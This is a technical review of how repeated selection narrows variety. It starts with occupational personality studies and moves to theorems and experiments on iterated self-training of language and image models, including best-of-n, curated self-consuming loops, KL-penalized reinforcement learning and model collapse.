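The largest study to follow people over time is *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), which examines occupations rather than employers. It uses a representative German survey that measured the Big Five personality traits in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. For every pair of people, the researchers added up the differences between the two people's answers to 15 questions, giving a total between 0 (identical answers) and 90.

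In 2005 the personalities of two workers differed by 23.43 points on average. For pairs who stayed in or joined the same occupation over the next four years, the average was 22.83, less than 3 percent lower. Knowing that two people do the same job is therefore very little help in judging how similar their personalities are.

Rossetti and colleagues then separated three ways this similarity could arise. People with similar personalities did tend to join similar occupations, which combines the effects of attraction and selection. But personality, age and gender together explained only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the variation in how far apart people's new occupations were.

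To test attrition, the researchers took pairs of people who started in the same occupation and compared pairs in which both stayed with pairs in which one stayed and the other moved to a different occupation.

| Period | Average distance at the start, both stayed | Average distance at the start, one left |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 22.85 | 22.90 |
| 2009–2013 | 23.33 | 23.52 |
| 2013–2017 | 22.48 | 22.83 |
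| 2005–2017 | 22.68 | 22.90 |

People who left were less typical in every period, but by at most about 1.6 percent. The paper reports all four gaps as statistically significant, but its test overstates how certain the result is because it treats each pair as a separate observation, although each person appears in many pairs. The first period has over a million pairs.

The third process, adaptation, is not part of Schneider's theory. People who stayed in similar occupations became more alike than their starting personalities would have predicted. Between 2005 and 2009, working in very different occupations rather than the same one added about 0.45 points to the difference between two people's personalities, other things being equal. Jobs seem to change people a little, so long-serving staff would become somewhat alike even if employers hired at random.

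### How much of the narrowing comes from selection

Personality appears to narrow slightly, perhaps by a few percent of the spread, but not consistently in the same traits. In the Korean companies, extraversion narrowed the most, but it varied more among Denton's longer-serving managers, and Germans who stayed in similar occupations from 2005 to 2017 did not grow more alike in it. In the German data, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism helped predict which occupations people joined, but conscientiousness did not.

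It is uncertain how much selection contributes to this. Oh and colleagues rank it first among the causes of narrowing within companies, but Rossetti and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of attraction. Attrition appears to have only a weak effect in both the oil company and the German survey. Adaptation has some effect, at least within occupations.

A small effect of selection on personality is consistent with the formulas for restriction of range. If interview ratings correlate 0.2 with extraversion, hiring the top tenth of applicants by interview removes only about 3 percent of the variance in extraversion. Hiring the top tenth on extraversion itself would remove 83 percent. The field studies mostly measure traits that employers select on only loosely, so they don't show that selection is generally weak. They also leave open whether colleagues grow more alike in ability or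 in how they solve problems, and they are a poor guide to how much a strong filter on a model's outputs would narrow the feature it selects on.

### Applicant pools and model-generated pools

Employers choose from people they did not produce, whereas in iterated self-training the current model generates all the candidates. Suppose each round of selection removes 4 percent of the variance in some trait. If a firm hires from the same outside population every year, each year's new staff have 96 percent of that population's variance. If each round's candidates instead vary only as much as the ones kept in the round before, 66 percent of the variance is left after ten rounds. Training can also add or remove variety in other ways, so this only illustrates how a small effect could build up.

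Applicant pools depend partly on the job and the employer, because people decide where to apply. *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests* (1994), the source of the 10 percent figure in the dispute over range corrections, found that applicants for all but the simplest jobs varied somewhat less in ability than the broad comparison group. For nine pools in ten, the standard deviation was within 20 percent of that group's. *Job-specific applicant pools and national norms for personality scales* (2003) found only small reductions in the spread of personality scores.

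Newer data suggest that applicant pools have narrowed. *Naturally Occurring Selection* (2019) found applicants for the same job substantially more alike in ability than the 1994 study had, and a simulation suggested that educational requirements were the main reason. In data published by Steel and Fariborzi with *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, the average standard deviation of applicants' ability scores in 21 occupations fell from 7.5 in the earliest period, which began in the 1970s, to 5.8 in 2014. But their estimate of the standard deviation for the whole country fell by about as much, from 8.1 to 6.0, so people may not have been sorting themselves into jobs any more than before. And if educational requirements are the main cause, pools can narrow even if applicants aren't drawn to staff who resemble them.

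Internal promotion is closer to self-training, because the firm has already selected and shaped the candidates. Jackson and colleagues found that executives promoted from inside a bank resembled the existing top team more than outside recruits did. Some of that resemblance is automatic, because length of service was one of the characteristics they compared.

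## Mathematical results on repeated selection

Most theorems on repeated selection assume that each new model reproduces the kept answers in their exact proportions. This assumption makes the effect calculable, but it means the theorems describe an idealized form of training.

An example with three answers illustrates most of the results. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 50 percent. A and B are both correct, perhaps reached by different methods, and C is wrong.

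### One round of best-of-n

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.5, and the reward puts A slightly ahead of B and both well ahead of C. The developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. C is kept only if all four answers are C, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.3 percent. B is kept if the four include at least one B and no A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ − 0.5⁴, or 6.7 percent. A is kept the other 87 percent of the time.

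Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This formula depends only on the order of the rewards. A beats B just as often whether its reward is higher by 0.001 points or by 10, so an accidental preference in the reward has the same effect as an important one.

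The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is an average over the new distribution's answers. For each answer, it takes the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. To find it for best-of-n, give every sample a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of samples it beats. If ties are negligible, the ranks of random samples are spread evenly, and the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of that density from an even spread is

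∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, the formula gives 0.64. Researchers had often used it as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. An answer with a sizable probability covers a range of ranks, and combining those ranks can only make the two distributions harder to tell apart. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.52. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

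The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely turns up twice among the samples, as with long texts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 4 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.024.

KL divergence is a poor measure of lost variety. A filter that keeps every correct answer and discards C produces a divergence of 0.69 from the original model, which is larger than best-of-4 produces, but it leaves B at 20 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under best-of-4. A model that always gave answer A would have a divergence of only 0.92.

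### Repeating the round

After a pass/fail filter, the model gives correct answer A 80 percent of the time and correct answer B 20 percent. Every later sample is correct, so the filter removes nothing, and A and B keep their original ratio of 4 to 1 however many rounds follow. The model loses variety only once, when the filter removes the wrong answer.

Best-of-4 with a slight preference behaves very differently. Each further round raises the probabilities in the formula to the fourth power again, so two rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and five rounds to one round of best-of-1,024.

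| Selection | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Pass/fail filter, any number of rounds | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Best-of-4, A slightly preferred, one round | 87.0% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Best-of-4, A slightly preferred, two rounds | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Best-of-4, B slightly preferred, one round | 59.4% | 34.4% | 6.3% |
| Best-of-4, B slightly preferred, two rounds | 18.5% | 81.5% | under 0.01% |
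| Best-of-4, B slightly preferred, three rounds | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Either correct answer can take over, and the reward's slight preference decides which. A's head start delays B by only about a round.

When a fair filter keeps only a few answers, the variety it loses by chance can also be calculated. If variety is the probability that two random answers differ, the model that gives A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent has a variety of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If the developer keeps m correct answers to the prompt in each round and the new model reproduces their proportions, two answers from the new model copy the same kept answer with probability 1/m, and so match. Otherwise they copy two independent samples from the old model, which differ with probability 0.32. Expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/m each round. Population geneticists use the same formula for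 the random loss of gene variants in small populations.

With m = 4, on average 75 percent of the variety remains after one round and 6 percent after ten. With m = 64, 85 percent remains after ten. Eventually only one answer survives, which is A with probability 80 percent and B with probability 20 percent. Over thousands of similar prompts, A would still outnumber B by 4 to 1, so a developer who looked only at the totals would see no change, even though the model now had only one answer to each prompt.

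Smaller training steps lose less variety. If each step moves the model only a tenth of the way toward the proportions among the kept outputs, it multiplies the variety by 1 − 0.01/m. With m = 4, ten such steps leave 97.5 percent of the variety, compared with 75 percent after one full step, but they need ten times as many samples.

### The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues

The founding result on the long-run effects of repeated selection comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, which they wrote with image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. A public dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them.

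In this version of the cycle, the current model produces K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model exactly reproduces the distribution of the picks. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward, so a candidate one point ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Unlike best-of-n, this rule depends on the size of the lead.

With very many candidates, each round multiplies every answer's probability by e^r, where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(tr). At the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β, the multiplier is e^(r/β), so t rounds of picking and retraining lead to the same model as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. With few candidates the process is slower, because one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K, the number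 of candidates.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average reward keeps rising, and that it rises faster when rewards vary more. Their proof concerns w = eʳ rather than r itself. With very many candidates, the average of w after a round is E[w²]/E[w], which equals

E[w] + Var(w)/E[w]

The gain in average w is the variance of w divided by its mean. For any number of candidates K, the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance divided by the largest possible w. Since w has a ceiling, the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. For example, suppose A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. With many candidates, the share of correct answers rises from 50 percent to 73, 88 and then 95 percent over three rounds, while the gains in average w shrink from 0.40 to 0.26 to 0.12.

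Their main theorem is that repeated selection converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided the original model gives those outputs some probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the limit is 80 percent A and 20 percent B. If A's reward is 0.1 higher, the limit is A alone, but the model approaches it slowly under this gentler rule. The odds of A against B grow by about 10.5 percent a round, from 4 to 1 at the start to about 11 to 1 after ten rounds and 600 to 1 after fifty. Best-of-4 shifts the odds further in two rounds than this rule does in fifty.

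Only the variance of the reward must vanish, so the variety that survives depends on how many outputs tie for the top reward. A pass/fail checker creates many ties. A reward model gives almost every text a slightly different score, so the theorem implies that very few texts would eventually survive. In the hiring formulas, selection doesn't change the variance of a trait unrelated to the test score. But if only one text survives, its wording and method are fixed even if the reward never measured them.

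The theorem holds whether or not the reward measures quality, so a rising average reward is not evidence that it does. As the spread of rewards shrinks to zero, the correlation between reward and quality in the model's outputs also falls toward zero because of restriction of range, even if the reward is a good measure of quality.

Ferbach and colleagues ran the cycle on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 by the picking rule. When they rewarded a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up making only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it scored highest, which was not meant to favor any class. But the classifier's confidence differed from class to class, and the classes' shares of the generated images became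 more and more unequal. When they trained on two real images for every selected one, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

### Reference data and conflicting preferences

The real images in that experiment acted as reference data, a fixed set of examples included in every round of training. Outputs saved from the original model can serve the same purpose. If reference data make up a share α of the training mix, the probability of each answer never falls below α times its probability in the reference data. With half the data from the original model, B could never fall below 5 percent.

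Ferbach and colleagues also bound how far the whole distribution can drift. Let λ be the number of selected examples per reference example. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four candidates per pick (K = 4) and one selected example for every ten reference examples, the bound is 0.36. The average of w still ends higher than it started. The condition on λ is strict because, with four candidates, the selected examples must make up less than a quarter of the data.

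STaR and ReST-EM restart training from the base model each round, but they still draw new samples from the latest trained model. If each model fit its training distribution exactly, the restart would make no difference, so it isn't equivalent to adding reference data.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theorem to people with varied and inconsistent tastes. They treat the differences as random variation, drawn separately for each candidate. This variation averages out, so without reference data the model still converges to the answers with the highest average appeal. They prove this limit is unstable, because a tiny change in the reward can produce a completely different model. In the three-answer example, a tie leaves A at 80 percent, but even the smallest lasting preference eventually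 takes it to 100 percent or zero. With enough reference data, the limit is unique, and a small change in the reward changes it only slightly. For a finite number of candidates, their threshold is the same as the one Ferbach and colleagues need to bound the drift. It is a sufficient condition, so loops with less reference data may also be stable.

Varied tastes can preserve variety if each person applies one consistent preference to the whole set of candidates. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which each pick uses one of two conflicting rewards, chosen at random. If each reward strongly favors its own group of answers, the model settles on a mixture of the two groups. Each group's share is close to the share of picks made with its reward, whatever its share was at the start. A rare group survives because people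 who prefer it will pick it from a large set of candidates even when only a few of the candidates belong to it.

Mild preferences protect variety less. Suppose one pick in ten uses a reward that favors A over B, and the rest use a reward that favors B by the same margin. Under the update rule of Falahati and colleagues, A ends up with about 6 percent of the answers if the margin is 3 points, but disappears if it is half a point. Variety can also keep shrinking within each group, because the answers in a group still compete.

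### Does a KL penalty preserve variety?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Developers often think of the penalty as a way to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training usually leads to a narrow model, because the best solution to this problem is itself narrow. For any two answers, their odds at the optimum are

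(odds under the starting model) × exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a common setting, the exponential is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Ferbach and colleagues' equivalence implies that this is as much selection as a thousand rounds of picking from many candidates.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds don't change. A correct answer that starts a million times rarer than another correct answer stays a million times rarer, however weak the penalty is. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which one ends up more likely. If A starts four times as likely as B but B's reward is 0.1 higher, B overtakes A only when β is below 0.1/log 4, or about 0.07.

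Whether this counts as collapse depends partly on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. That is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that definition, a model can fail by keeping the imbalance it started with. Their argument shows that reinforcement learning removes answers with slightly lower rewards. For answers with equal rewards, it shows only that the optimum doesn't correct the initial imbalance.

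One of their experiments produced more narrowing than this formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2. Both earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps them in their original proportions. But with the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model had favored. Chance loss or the path training took could explain why a run settled on one number.

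GX-Chen and colleagues then added a bonus to the reward for good but rare answers, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the three-answer example, B would get an extra β × log 4. Many runs with this correction kept producing both numbers in nearly equal amounts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards.

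### When the model can't represent the best solution

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes another way to lose variety with a pass/fail reward. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, which in the example is A at 80 percent and B at 20. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. When β is small, even a slight gain in the share of correct answers outweighs any drift from the base model. The easiest way to be correct almost every time is to memorize one or a few right answers.

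Dymetman demonstrates this with a model that writes three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. An answer is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone.

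A more capable version, which could represent the filtered distribution exactly, also collapsed when training began from the base model with a very small β. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Training can therefore miss an optimum with varied outputs even when the model could represent it, which may be what happened with the numbers 1 and 2. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem, and results from a model with 27 possible outputs are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a language model.

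### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions the average is taken over. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own answers, so it heavily penalizes answers that have almost no probability under the target distribution but gives little weight to good answers the model has stopped producing. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and penalizes the model for leaving any of them out. Standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimizing reverse KL to the optimal distribution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attribute much of the loss of variety to the use of reverse KL.

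GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match a varied target with either direction of KL, so the target matters more. They also point out that changing the penalty to forward KL changes the target without guaranteeing variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound for the forward KL penalty. If the starting model gives A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, A's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.001, then B's share at the optimum is at most 0.2 percent. That is vastly more than reverse KL would leave, but only a hundredth of B's original share.

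Minimizing forward KL can also leave accuracy low when the model can't fit the target. In Dymetman's three-token example, the model with the smallest forward KL to the filtered distribution was right only 39 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the base model. It covered the correct sequences by also allowing many wrong ones.

Supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs works much like minimizing forward KL, since it averages over the kept answers. If the direction of the KL divergence were the main cause of narrowing, rejection sampling should narrow a model less than GRPO does. Xiong and colleagues found that it narrows a model more, so other causes must matter too, such as rejection sampling's lack of any training signal from wrong answers.

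### How real training differs

Many of these theorems describe the limit of infinitely many rounds, while self-training usually stops after a few. Under Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule, five rounds are as strong as RLHF with β = 0.2, which is mild. But best-of-n can do serious damage in five rounds, as the three-answer example shows.

Real networks do not fit their training data exactly. They generalize from the examples, so a network may keep producing a method that happened to be missing from one round's kept answers, which would slow the loss of methods by chance. But imperfect fitting can also speed up the loss of variety, as in Dymetman's example.

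Most of the theorems also assume a fixed reward, but developers may retrain or replace a reward model between rounds. If successive versions favor different answers, the effect could resemble that of the alternating rewards Falahati and colleagues studied. But each small change could also send the model toward a different narrow limit, given the instability Zhao and colleagues found.

The calculations treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same network for all of them. This sharing should reduce losses due to chance. If a thousand similar prompts, each with four kept answers, shape one general preference between A and B, the effective m is closer to 4,000 than to 4. But sharing does not protect against a consistent bias in the reward. If one method earns slightly more reward on many prompts, the model's preference for it could spread to prompts where both methods earn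 the same reward.

Finally, the basic theorem assumes no new data. Even without selection, a model that trains only on its own outputs can accumulate errors over many rounds. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a constant share of real data keeps the accumulated drift bounded. If a tenth of the data is real, the paper's bound on the drift never exceeds ten times its value for a single round. Models also train on text from other models, and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) finds that this makes the models in a network more alike, even without selection. Outside text might therefore add variety to one model's answers while reducing the differences between models.

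## Experiments with repeated rounds of self-training

Filtering can reduce a model's variety, and so can learning from a limited number of samples. To measure how much the filter contributes, an experiment needs a control that runs the same loop without the filter, using the same number of samples and rounds.

### Loops without a filter

In 2023, several groups tested what happens when language models train on text from earlier models. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) notes that most such studies did not filter the generated text, so they can serve as a rough control.

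Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a network of 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 different logic expressions that all evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". A program can check these expressions. The network then generated 10,000 expressions, a new network was trained on only those, and the process was repeated for 50 generations. A sample of 10,000 expressions contained only about 400 different ones by generation 15, fewer than ten by generation 21, and one by generation 39.

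The share of expressions that evaluated to true fell by about 20 percent at first, then reached 100 percent by generation 6, although nothing in the loop checked for truth. The loop amplified whatever was already common, so when the researchers started from false expressions, the output moved toward all false instead. Of five runs that started from an even mixture, one quickly became all true, one quickly became all false, one drifted toward true, and two were still balanced after ten generations.

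Chance losses can't explain such a fast collapse. If each network had exactly reproduced its 10,000 training examples, the probability that two random expressions differ would have shrunk by 0.01 percent per generation, or 0.4 percent over 39 generations. A more likely cause is the sampling temperature of 0.8, which raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. Each new network learns the sharpened probabilities, and the next round sharpens them again. If a network chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, and every generation fits its data exactly, the first token reaches 87 percent after ten generations and more than 99.99 percent after twenty.

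The best-known study of these loops is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They call the effect "model collapse". Their theoretical argument starts from chance, with rare outcomes dropping out of finite samples until only one outcome is left.

Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, an open model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them and trained the next model on the continuations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. But they generated the continuations by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. This is a form of selection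 with the model's own probability as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show what plain random sampling would do.

### How much depends on the sampling settings

In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) varied the sampling settings directly. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on its own text for nine rounds and measured every resulting model with the same sampler. The measures included the number of different words and collision entropy, which rises by one bit each time the chance that two random words from the text match is halved. The last column of the table compares perplexity on a Jane Austen novel with its value before self-training.

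| Sampling during the loop | Different words | Collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times |
| Temperature 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times |
| Temperature 1 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times |
| Temperature 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | −95% | −1.22 | 22.4 times |

Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, in this case those that together make up 80 percent of the probability. Like a temperature of 0.9, it removed most of the vocabulary. In ten settings covering five languages and several small models, the number of different words or characters fell by 59 to 92 percent with top-p 0.8. Without it, the change ranged from a 58 percent loss to a 46 percent gain.

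Plain sampling at temperature 1 reduced GPT-2's vocabulary, but the model also relied less on its most common words, which is an increase in variety by another measure. The share of "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent. The size of the vocabulary loss also depends on how much text the researcher counts. It was 24 percent in the first 13,000 words, rather than 43 percent. Above temperature 1 the vocabulary grew, but the model predicted human text much worse, so much of the new variety was probably noise.

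Some of the loss at temperature 1 may not be caused by self-generated text. Models that Srivastava trained on human writing also used about 36 percent fewer distinct words after training, measured with a slightly different sampling method, even as their predictions of human text improved. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this by starting two series of models from the same original and giving them equal amounts of training. In each round, one series trains on the previous model's text and the other on fresh real text, so any difference between them comes from the source of the text.

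Real data slowed the losses in most of these experiments. When Briesch and colleagues let the training set grow instead of replacing it, diversity fell by about 36 percent over 50 generations if all the new data came from the model, and by about 11 percent if a quarter of it was fresh. They measured diversity by how many edits it takes to turn one expression into another. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that in numerous studies errors stayed bounded, which still allows some loss, when generated text supplemented the original data instead of replacing it. According to *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025), an influential early study of image generators found that only a steady supply of fresh data consistently helped.

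### Loops that keep only good answers

Wu and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of self-training with a filter. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on problems in general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first round used the answers supplied with each dataset. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. The researchers then trained it on the correct answers (repeated SFT), trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers (repeated DPO), or alternated between the two methods.

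Single-try accuracy generally rose, then leveled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B's accuracy in grade-school mathematics rose from 61.8 percent after the first round to a best of 68.9 percent with SFT, 71.0 percent with DPO and 72.8 percent with alternation between the two. In competition mathematics, it rose from 11.6 percent to between 15.3 and 17.6 percent, depending on the method.

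Wu and colleagues measured the variety of Mistral-7B's answers by their wording, meaning and equations. Variety fell on all three measures under all three training methods, though DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than SFT did. They plot these declines but don't give the numbers in the main text, so the size of the declines is hard to compare with other results.

Variety fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones. In theory, a right-or-wrong filter shouldn't cause this, because it leaves the relative proportions of the correct answers unchanged. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.75 and top-p of 0.95, probably contributed because they favor tokens that are already likely. For example, a single token might decide between two correct methods that start at 80 and 20 percent. If the model learned the sampled proportions exactly, five rounds at temperature 0.75 would reduce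 the second method to 0.3 percent, even without a filter. Real training is less exact, and the study didn't include an unfiltered loop with the same settings, which would have shown how much the filter added.

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned to solve new problems. They collected the test problems that a later model solved but the first-round model got wrong, and gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them, so self-training had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, where 64 tries would often include a lucky guess.

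Transfer to new problems depended on the method. After training on grade-school mathematics, the models were tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with repeated SFT and with alternating between SFT and DPO, but rose with repeated DPO. The gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods, and Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved overall accuracy while making the models worse at harder problems. Their measure doesn't establish that, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 40 to 50 percent on the easiest problems and stayed at 10 percent on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 with no loss on the hard problems.

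Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, found a similar loss of variety at temperature 1, so low temperature can't be the whole explanation. They trained Mistral-7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, with 32 samples per problem. When they kept every answer with the right result, the share of distinct equations among correct answers dropped sharply. The chance of finding several different correct answers in a set of samples rose at first and then fell, and pass@k ended close to that of a model trained only on the original solutions.

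Variety held up when Zeng and colleagues added the score of a process reward model, which rates every step of a solution. They suggest that the finer score selects high-quality reasoning of different kinds, but they didn't test this explanation. The filter may instead have become looser. It gives each solution 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, adds the process score, and keeps the solution if the total is above zero, so a wrong answer with a positive process score would also get through. With their own method, B-STaR, which adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold in every round, pass@32 kept improving throughout training.

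Errors in the filter can also reduce pass@k. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained repeatedly on its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Pass@k declined over the rounds when a Qwen model ten times as large judged the answers, but not when the filter used the true answers. The larger model approved some wrong answers, and the smaller model came to repeat them on those problems. This result involves both diversity loss and misspecification, because the filter's mistakes determined which answer the model settled on.

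Singh and colleagues found that filtered self-training could raise pass@k. After ReST-EM training, Google's PaLM 2-L did better than the base model at every number of tries they tested, although the gain was typically largest for a single try. When they took the most common answer from 64 samples per question, training raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 44.0 to 48.8 percent. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. But on a smaller set of programming problems, accuracy fell in the second round, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

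These findings are compatible because pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers. In the experiments with a reliable filter, the evidence that models lose variety in wording and method is clearer than the evidence that they can solve fewer problems.

### Which experiments isolate the filter?

None of these loops compares filtered with unfiltered training while also measuring variety among correct answers.

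| Experiment | Filters compared | Unfiltered version | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Correct answers only | No | Wording, meaning, equations |
| Zeng and colleagues | Correct answers, with or without step scores | No | Equations, pass@k |
| *Mind the Gap* | True answers or a larger model | No | Pass@k |
| Singh and colleagues | Correct answers only | No | Pass@k |

*Mind the Gap* comes closest to isolating one factor, because its two loops differ in how the answers are judged. The comparison separates the effect of the judge's errors from the effect of filtering with true answers, but it does not separate the effect of filtering from that of resampling. Singh and colleagues compare a trained model with its starting point, which measures the combined effect of the filter, the sampling settings and the extra training.

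*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own programming answers: using them unfiltered, or filtering them first with the same model's checks. Unfiltered training lowered the model's accuracy on two versions of a programming benchmark, while filtered training raised it. The filter therefore improved quality, but accuracy alone doesn't show how it affected variety.

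The contrast is more visible in *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), which illustrates two loops that generate images of handwritten digits. In the first, image quality deteriorates. In the second, which keeps only high-quality images for the next round, diversity declines. This fits the idea that filtering improves quality but reduces variety, but it is an illustration with simple images, and the filter judged quality by degree. A right-or-wrong check on a mathematics problem could have a different effect, as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem on ties implies.

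### Changing the candidates instead of the filter

A filter can only keep answers the model produces. Gurung and colleagues tested how much more a model learns if its candidate answers take deliberately different approaches. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and concentrated on programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 tries.

The researchers generated varied candidates in two ways. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In their own method, GROOT, the model draws up a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, and picks different paths through it. Under both methods, the model then solves the problem once per approach, following a hidden instruction and reasoning as if it had thought of the approach itself. They discarded answers that mentioned the instruction and trained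 the model on the rest in the usual format. At test time, the model saw only the problem.

The table shows average results on hard problems from two benchmarks not used in training. The number of samples is per training problem.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary, 4 samples, correct only | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
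| Ordinary, 64 samples, correct only | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary, 64 samples at temperature 1.5, correct only | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 samples, correct only | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| GROOT, 4 samples, wrong only | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples, correct only | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 samples, wrong only | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Training on four ordinary filtered samples per problem raised pass@1 from 0.5 to 0.7 percent on test problems from the same source as the training data, but lowered pass@64 from 21.9 to 19.8 percent. Slight narrowing would produce this pattern, although the differences are small.

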